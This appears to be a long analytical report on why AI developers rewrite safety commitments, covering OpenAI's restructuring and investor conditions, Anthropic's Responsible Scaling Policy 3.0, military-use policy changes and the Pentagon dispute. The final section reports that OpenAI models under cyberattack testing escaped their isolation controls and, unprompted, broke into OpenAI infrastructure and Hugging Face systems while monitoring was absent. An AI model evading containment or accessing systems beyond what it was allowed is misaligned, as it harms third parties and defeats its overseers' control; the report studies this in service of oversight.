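A company that needs money badly enough can change its promises even if its leaders stay the same. Investors may attach conditions to their money, and the company may come to depend on the supplier of its computing power. Before selling shares to the public, it may want a structure that ordinary shareholders will accept. These pressures can affect safety promises even if nobody asks for weaker safety rules. For example, an investor who only wants a normal share of the profits can push a company to change its structure, which can affect who is able to enforce its safety promises.

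OpenAI's legal form is the clearest case, because some of its investors put the link between money and structure in writing.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donations could not pay for the computing power it came to need, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. OpenAI's website advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

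In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work but no longer control it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The rest of the conversion went ahead in October.

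| Date | Financing | Structure and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Donations | Founders set up a nonprofit |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | OpenAI creates a subsidiary with capped profits |
| Late 2024 | Investors put in $6.6 billion, which becomes debt unless OpenAI converts | |
| December 2024 | | OpenAI plans to end the nonprofit's control |
| 31 March 2025 | SoftBank agrees to invest up to $40 billion, half of it conditional | |
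| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2025 | | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |
| 28 October 2025 | Microsoft's stake becomes 27% | OpenAI completes the public benefit corporation |
| November 2025 | | OpenAI's newly released tax filing omits "safely" from its mission |
| 26 December 2025 | SoftBank pays its last $22.5 billion | |

### What the investors' contracts required

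According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more traditional company, in which investors could own shares without a cap on profits.

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank set a similar condition on a much larger sum. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a plan to invest $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would shrink to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the rules for who gets paid from a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI stood to lose half of the $40 billion, although Fortune (2025) reported that it could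 seek the difference from other investors.

SoftBank's published condition was about dividing profits and did not mention the nonprofit's control. About five weeks after signing, OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control. It still replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares, and *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2025) confirms that SoftBank paid in full. SoftBank apparently cared more about the cap on profits than about who appointed the directors.

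The SoftBank contract cannot have caused the December plan, which was three months older. The earlier round could have, but its investors may simply have formalized a conversion that OpenAI already intended. The contracts clearly added a deadline and a large penalty for missing it. They also made this rewrite unusually easy to predict. Anyone who read SoftBank's announcement in April 2025 could learn that OpenAI had about nine months to change its structure or risk losing $20 billion, but not who would control the new company.

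OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework 15 days after signing with SoftBank. The published terms don't mention safety policies, and the former head of Preparedness had already worked on the new text. But investors can also apply pressure informally, so they may still have influenced the rewrite.

The choice of date also affects whether the framework fits the prediction that a rewrite comes within six months of a substantial change in structure. The new framework came less than four months after OpenAI announced its restructuring plan, which fits the prediction, but six months and 13 days before the company completed the restructuring, which does not.

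### The pull towards an ordinary company

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and plans to raise its profits by making it "dirty". Many shareholders might prefer to keep it clean, but each has so few votes that none feels responsible for the outcome, so they accept the higher price. Directors who foresee this make the company dirty themselves to keep control of it. Even without a bidder, directors may do the same if they believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

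OpenAI did not fit this account, because it was private and its board did not answer to shareholders. The Harvard chapter instead looks for pressure from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also owned a stake and supplied OpenAI's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing the servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

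So when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it faced two groups that could have destroyed the company by leaving. If this is right, shielding a board from shareholders leaves it exposed to people with the same interest in profit and more power to act on it. The October 2025 deal somewhat reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft lost its exclusive cloud rights but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

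The chapter presents its reading of the crisis as speculative. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because the board had explained so little. The theory also can't explain why OpenAI restructured in 2025 rather than 2022, because staff and suppliers had already had an interest in its profits for years. The financing deadlines explain the timing better.

Amoral drift does not have to be gradual, despite its name. OpenAI kept its first legal form for a little over three years and its second for more than six, and each change moved it closer to an ordinary company. This resembles the pattern found in research on friction, in which steady pressure produces occasional large changes.

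One remedy the chapter discusses is low-cost debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the company's social mission. Profit-minded shareholders would lose out because the new shares would dilute theirs. The 2024 investors used nearly the reverse arrangement, in which their money would become debt unless OpenAI gave up its cap on profits. The main concern raised in the chapter is that few investors would buy debt designed to protect a social mission. OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the costs of developing AGI.

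Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry that people appointed to guard a company's mission may provoke investors into removing the protection altogether. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis, after which the safety-minded directors were gone and Altman remained. But Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians,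 so there is little evidence to generalise from.

### What the attorneys general changed

The best argument against the theory of amoral drift is that OpenAI did not get the structure it had planned. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general can sue when a charity's directors neglect its purpose. It therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

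Under their agreement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not financial interests.

These conditions put the nonprofit in a much stronger position than the December 2024 plan would have, though the result is mixed compared with the old structure. OpenAI removed the cap on profits, which had limited how much anyone could gain from taking risks. But the powers of the safety committee, which the board had created itself, now rest on an agreement with the state.

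The effect of public pressure is harder to assess. Former employees, academics and California nonprofits wrote to the attorneys general, and some asked them to block the conversion. The attorneys general did impose conditions, but there's no clear evidence that any particular letter led to one of them.

Ebrahim thinks that the attorneys general settled for too little. When the health insurer Health Net stopped being a nonprofit in 1992, regulators made it give 80% of its shares to a separate health foundation, whereas the OpenAI Foundation received 26%. The Foundation still appoints the company's whole board, so Ebrahim confuses ownership with control when he argues that it has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. His stronger objection is that most of the directors were overseeing themselves, because all but one served on the boards of both the Foundation and the company when he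 wrote.

Fried has almost the opposite concern. He thinks OpenAI's mission guardians are hardly more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman. He doesn't expect the current group to do anything drastic, but their successors could again make a decision that investors find intolerable.

### The missing word "safely"

US charities describe their mission in an annual tax filing. In earlier filings, OpenAI said it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim noticed the change and sees it as an explicit sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of product safety.

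The new wording is weak evidence, because OpenAI had used it elsewhere for years. A former director who helped dismiss Altman in 2023 described the mission in nearly the same words, and so did SoftBank in March 2025. OpenAI may simply have updated the tax form to match its usual wording. Fried calls the removal "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

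But the mission matters more under the new agreement, because directors must consider only the mission when they decide about safety. Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold them accountable under a mission that never mentions safety. The deletion of the phrase about financial return may be more revealing than the one that drew attention, because it brought OpenAI's stated mission closer to the terms its investors had asked for.

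### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic raises money so often that a policy rewrite could closely follow a funding round by coincidence. The company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy twelve days after raising $30 billion, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the new version for a year by then. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists large deals in March, September and November 2025 and February 2026. A $65 billion round followed in May, and the public share sale in November. A date picked at random between the first of these deals and the end of November 2026 would have had about a one-in-four chance of falling within a month after one of them.

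A public share sale could still affect commitments in ways a private funding round does not. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors might value Anthropic's stock less because it is a public benefit corporation. If markets push companies to adopt ordinary corporate structures, we would expect Anthropic to have simplified its own before selling shares.

In its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic kept its public benefit status and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board. It also added a special share for its seven founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. This changes who has power, so it counts as a rewrite of Anthropic's governance. The share sale set its date, because the founders would receive the special share just before the sale closed.

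The direction of the change is hard to classify. The founders' share protects Anthropic from the takeover that Hart and Zingales imagined, since outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. But it also makes the company depend more on seven people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In June, Fried had described a supermajority of investors as having a similar power, and thought it would make the Trust more careful. Employees are among the superstakeholders that the Harvard chapter warns about, and they might oppose a Trust that tried to stop a profitable release.

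Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but suppliers can influence a company without votes, and large bills can also put pressure on it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised. If Anthropic has to pay much of this whether or not it is training and selling new models, a long pause becomes much harder to afford, even though no investor has asked it to weaken its pause commitments.

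Anthropic's deployment norms also changed before the sale. In September it said that its new models would trigger 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Fewer interventions may mean that Anthropic relaxed its safeguards, or that it got better at leaving harmless questions alone. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many dangerous requests got through before and after. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale, though at an earlier stage, so such preparations don't push every company in the same direction.

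Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Eleven days later, it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic therefore tightened its practice just after the largest funding event in its history. The new money may have made the delay easier for Anthropic to accept.

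Sceptics think caution can be good for the share price. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that in June, three days after submitting a confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called for preserving the option to slow AI development. It also cites commentators who suspect a commercial motive. This suspicion is hard to test, because a critic could explain looser rules as a search for revenue and stricter ones as marketing. A six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, since it uses up part of a lead that is usually only a few months long. But if investors reward the delay, the company loses less by it than it seems to, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

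Fried said in June that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. OpenAI's share sale will test this prediction, but *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since put off the sale, probably until 2027.

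## Do rewrites follow competitors' releases?

A developer that stops to make a model safer may lose customers, staff and influence to one that carries on. Anthropic gave this risk as its main justification for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's promise to pause.

AI developers have had rivals for as long as they have had safety frameworks, so competition in general can help explain why a company rewrites its promises, but not why it does so at a particular time. A rival's model release has a specific date, so if rewrites regularly followed releases, outsiders could treat each release as a warning that a rewrite might follow.

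### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The table shows the main changes, based on the new policy and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Old policy (version 2.2) | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
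| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Standards for two levels beyond current models | Plans for the next level only |
| Theft by state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment, once models are capable enough | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A single, higher threshold, with no promise of a written case |

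Anthropic now sets out two lists. The first contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. The matching recommendation is much harder to satisfy, because a developer would have to make a strong argument that not even a leading state or a malicious insider with full access could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

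The Frontier Safety Roadmap turns some of Anthropic's plans into public goals. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it, though the goals are not hard commitments. It has reached several so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat everything outside participants had found in the company's bug bounties, which pay people to report such weaknesses. This doesn't seem to have been an easy goal, since Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching it, but Anthropic also judged the result itself.

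Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The old policy set a consequence for inadequate safeguards, whereas the new one mostly requires Anthropic to disclose them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this requirement has already exposed a serious gap, because the August Risk Report revealed that the filters had been missing from contractors' chats for 11 months. Williams and Freund had written that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguards. That was true of the written policy, but the company's practice had fallen short of it.

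Disclosing a risk assessment helps only if its reasoning is sound. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, so outsiders got a better check than the published report alone would have allowed.

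### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In them, "highly capable" means a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
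- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The old policy had a competitor clause too. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the clause in version 2.0, in October 2024. The broader clause, in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

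Both policies therefore depended on rivals. The important difference is what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about them.

| What Anthropic knows about rivals | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Required safeguards or a pause | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All those at this level are well protected | Required safeguards or a pause | Delay until its protection is as good |
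| One is at or near this level without equivalent protection | May lower its safeguards | No promised delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Required safeguards or a pause | No promised delay |

The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. When it can't tell, the looser rule now applies instead of the stricter one.

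The second promise binds Anthropic only if every competitor at this level is well protected, so a single careless rival can also release Anthropic from it. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Anthropic added a procedural check. If it decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

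### Two different arguments for the rewrite

Anthropic calls its main reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others trained and released poorly protected models, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead.

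This is a prediction about what would happen after a pause. Anthropic's announcement cites no competitor's release. Anthropic did not say that a particular rival had overtaken it, and it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". If a rival had been about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could have used the clause it already had. Its decision to rewrite the whole policy instead suggests that it was not responding to any single competitor.

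Anthropic also argued that the old policy had worked badly. It wrote in its announcement that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies did not resolve the uncertainty, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain results persuaded few people.

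Asking what Anthropic would have changed without competitors helps separate the two arguments. It would still have had reason to replace ambiguous tests and rigid lists of safeguards, and it might also have wanted Risk Reports and a Roadmap. But it would have had much less reason to drop the promise to pause, since nobody could have overtaken it while it paused.

The same is true of Anthropic's point that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The announcement cites a security standard from the research organisation RAND, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, which RAND calls "currently not possible". A company without rivals could wait until the safeguards existed. It would lose revenue, perhaps for years, but would not fall behind a competitor. So the flaws in the old policy explain much of the rewrite, but competition is the main reason the pause commitment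 was removed.

The timing of the rewrite is harder to explain. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation, but Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. A competitor's release in early 2026 cannot have started work on the rewrite either, because that work was already well under way.

The release date of version 3.0 best fits an event involving Anthropic's own model. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so even this close timing doesn't identify a single cause.

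### Had Anthropic promised to pause whatever its rivals did?

If the old promise was always conditional, version 3.0 mostly made the condition clearer. If Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of competition, it abandoned a position it had taken knowing it had competitors.

Critics say that Anthropic staff described the policy as binding. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that none of them had said the promise depended on other companies making the same one. This critic made an exception for Karnofsky, describing his comments as clear and consistent.

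Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he had always seen if-then commitments as a route to regulation, and he had expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. It also described delaying development "if needed" without mentioning rivals, so both sides can find support in it.

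Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken its promises, and called the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that the company considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they viewed the change more favourably after studying the new policy.

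They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which might have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, but that would have given staff a reason to argue that each model added little to the danger competitors had already created. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

They also think that Anthropic could have promised more. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise would burden the company much or depend on competitors, so competition doesn't justify leaving them out. They argue that if Anthropic really believes companies can't solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

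### From version 3.1 to the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could pause even when the appendix did not require it. In version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This restores some of the old language but leaves the decision with the company.

Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines when a model counts as highly capable. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that AI capabilities as a whole had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In version 3.4, it ruled out cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Both clarifications probably make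 the threshold harder to reach, so any promise that depends on it would take effect later.

Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low at the time. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that METR had used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

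On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the promises about competitors had taken effect. The appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say there when they would arrive.

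Twenty days later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. It could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

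In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's actions as voluntary and unilateral. This is in tension with the argument for version 3.0, since Anthropic slowed down without a promise from its rivals to do the same. The two positions are compatible if a delay of weeks uses up only part of a lead, while a pause of several years would lose it. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

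Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after the announcement, but did not issue a new policy with the delay. Version 3.4 remained current. The page's subtitle now describes the policy as a voluntary framework, while an earlier copy referred to anticipating and securing against emerging threats. Amodei hopes to formalise the recent steps over time, but for now Anthropic's practice is stricter than its written promises.

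### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 clause comes closest to making a rival's release a trigger. It applies once a poorly protected rival model reaches High or Critical capability. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be better protected.

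These conditions put the burden of proof on OpenAI. If it cannot establish what a rival has done, its normal safeguards stay in force, as they did under Anthropic's old policy. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a careless rival's, that rival could not cite OpenAI as a reason to lower its own. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

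Such a clause might make rewrites less common. OpenAI could respond to a competitor by loosening its safeguards without changing its framework, and someone who counted only new versions would miss the response. In August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead.

### Copying or a common pressure?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause commitments. The companies may have copied one another, or the same pressures may have led each to a similar decision.

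The companies may have copied each other's competitor clauses, or they may have drawn on the same advice. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one six months later, and Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's, since both cover a rival that reaches a dangerous level without equivalent protection. But METR had already suggested wording for such clauses, which Karnofsky recommended in his 2024 paper.

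Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zhu's counts allow a rough check. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Naver all revised their frameworks between April and July 2026, after Anthropic's rewrite. Of the existing commitments they either weakened or strengthened, they weakened 58%, compared with 75% in the revisions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published before 2026. So other companies did not weaken their commitments at a higher rate after Anthropic's rewrite, though Zhu counted a minor promise the same as a promise to pause.

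A revision that comes after a rival's may have been written independently. Anthropic took about a year to produce version 3.0, and Google DeepMind published its next version less than two months later, so Google DeepMind had probably started work before it could read Anthropic's new text. But employees talk to people at other companies and sometimes move between them, so a company may learn of a rival's plans before they become public. To show copying, researchers would need drafts from before and after the rival's announcement.

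Copying can also strengthen commitments. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and Amodei describes one way this can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, because it supports his case for building a leading AI company. Still, his account shows why competition can either weaken or strengthen safety promises, since companies compete for cautious researchers as well as for customers.

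### Matching a rewrite to a release

Because rivals release models so often, a coincidence can easily look like a cause. Suppose a company has three main rivals, and each releases an important model every four months on average, at random times. Together they release 0.75 models a month. The chance of at least one release in the *m* months before any given date is

*P* = 1 − e^(−0.75*m*)

If competitors' releases had no effect on rewrites, a one-month window would still match about 53% of rewrites, and a six-month window about 99%. The six-month window that works reasonably well for changes of leadership is therefore useless for competitors' releases.

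More specific evidence could still connect a rewrite to a rival's release. The company might name the rival's model in its explanation, begin drafting just after the release, or loosen only the safeguards for an ability the rival had just made widely available. Anthropic's rewrite fits none of these descriptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is harder to judge because OpenAI has not said when it decided to add the competitor clause. But it has promised to say so publicly if it ever uses the clause, and outsiders could then compare the timing with the rival's release.

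## Do incidents and government pressure cause rewrites?

Incidents and government orders happen less often than rivals' releases, and their dates are usually public, so it is easier to check what a developer changed afterwards. An accident gives a company a reason to tighten its rules, but a government may want them loosened so that its armed forces can use a model.

### How four developers opened their models to the military

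Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military use. These limits are deployment norms, published in usage policies, the licence terms for Meta's Llama models, and Google's AI Principles, separately from the safety frameworks.

| Developer | Date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | No use of its services to harm people or develop weapons; the general military ban is gone |
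| Anthropic | June 2024 | One set of restrictions for all customers | Exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence; bans on uses such as weapons design and domestic surveillance remain |
| Meta | November 2024 | No military or warfare uses of Llama | The same public terms, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors |
| Google | February 2025 | A list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms | No list; a promise of human oversight and respect for international law |

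Google made the broadest change by dropping the whole list. Meta kept its general ban and announced the exception separately, so comparing versions of the licence would not reveal it.

No government had publicly threatened any of the four companies. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work that suited its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Meta announced its exception days after news reports that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. Three of the changes came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the new administration cannot explain the trend. The government was a large potential customer, which may have been enough to prompt the changes.

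### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon openly threatened Anthropic over its demand that AI contracts allow any lawful use of the models. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military, but it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept its terms. Anthropic publicly refused, and shortly before the deadline Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. After the deadline passed, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Hours later, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Atlas Daily described the deal as leaving room for surveillance of US citizens.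 OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and added more explicit wording within days.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while that case continued. Both early rulings left the final outcome open.

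Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline. The dispute with the Pentagon might have affected the day of publication, but it is unlikely to have affected the text. A spokeswoman denied any connection, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Her denial is plausible because Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for a year, and dropping the promise to pause did not give the Pentagon either of the things it was asking for.

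The strongest government pressure on any of these companies therefore failed to remove the limits it targeted, but it did change who supplied the military and on what terms. A government with several suppliers doesn't need to make one rewrite its policy if another will accept a contract the first refused.

### When governments want tighter limits

Less than four months later, the US government pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that the company publicly disagreed with the decision.

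This was one of the most abrupt changes in who could use a developer's models, and Anthropic made it without changing any safety commitment. Anyone watching only the company's policies would have seen no sign that it was coming. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* calls the episode a crisis of Anthropic's own making, because the company had spent months describing how dangerous such models could be. The article's timeline shows that these warnings came before the White House acted, but not that they persuaded it to act.

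Laws have had a milder effect on the text of commitments. xAI made a small revision just before California's new law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, can define catastrophic risk differently from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and only the legal document depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Because the documents are separate, OpenAI can revise either one without changing the other, provided that both still satisfy the law.

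### The Hugging Face incident

The best test of whether an incident leads to a rewrite is what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July the company was measuring how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had reduced their safeguards to show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

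OpenAI had monitoring that might have caught the Hugging Face breach, but it was not running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, such as its largest training runs and its staff's use of advanced models. After later tests, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which it did not use during research, would have prevented the incident.

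The incident also exposed a gap in the written policy. Astra, the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, was not involved, so the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a lower category. They did their damage before any release, when the 2025 framework required the least.

### How OpenAI's practice changed

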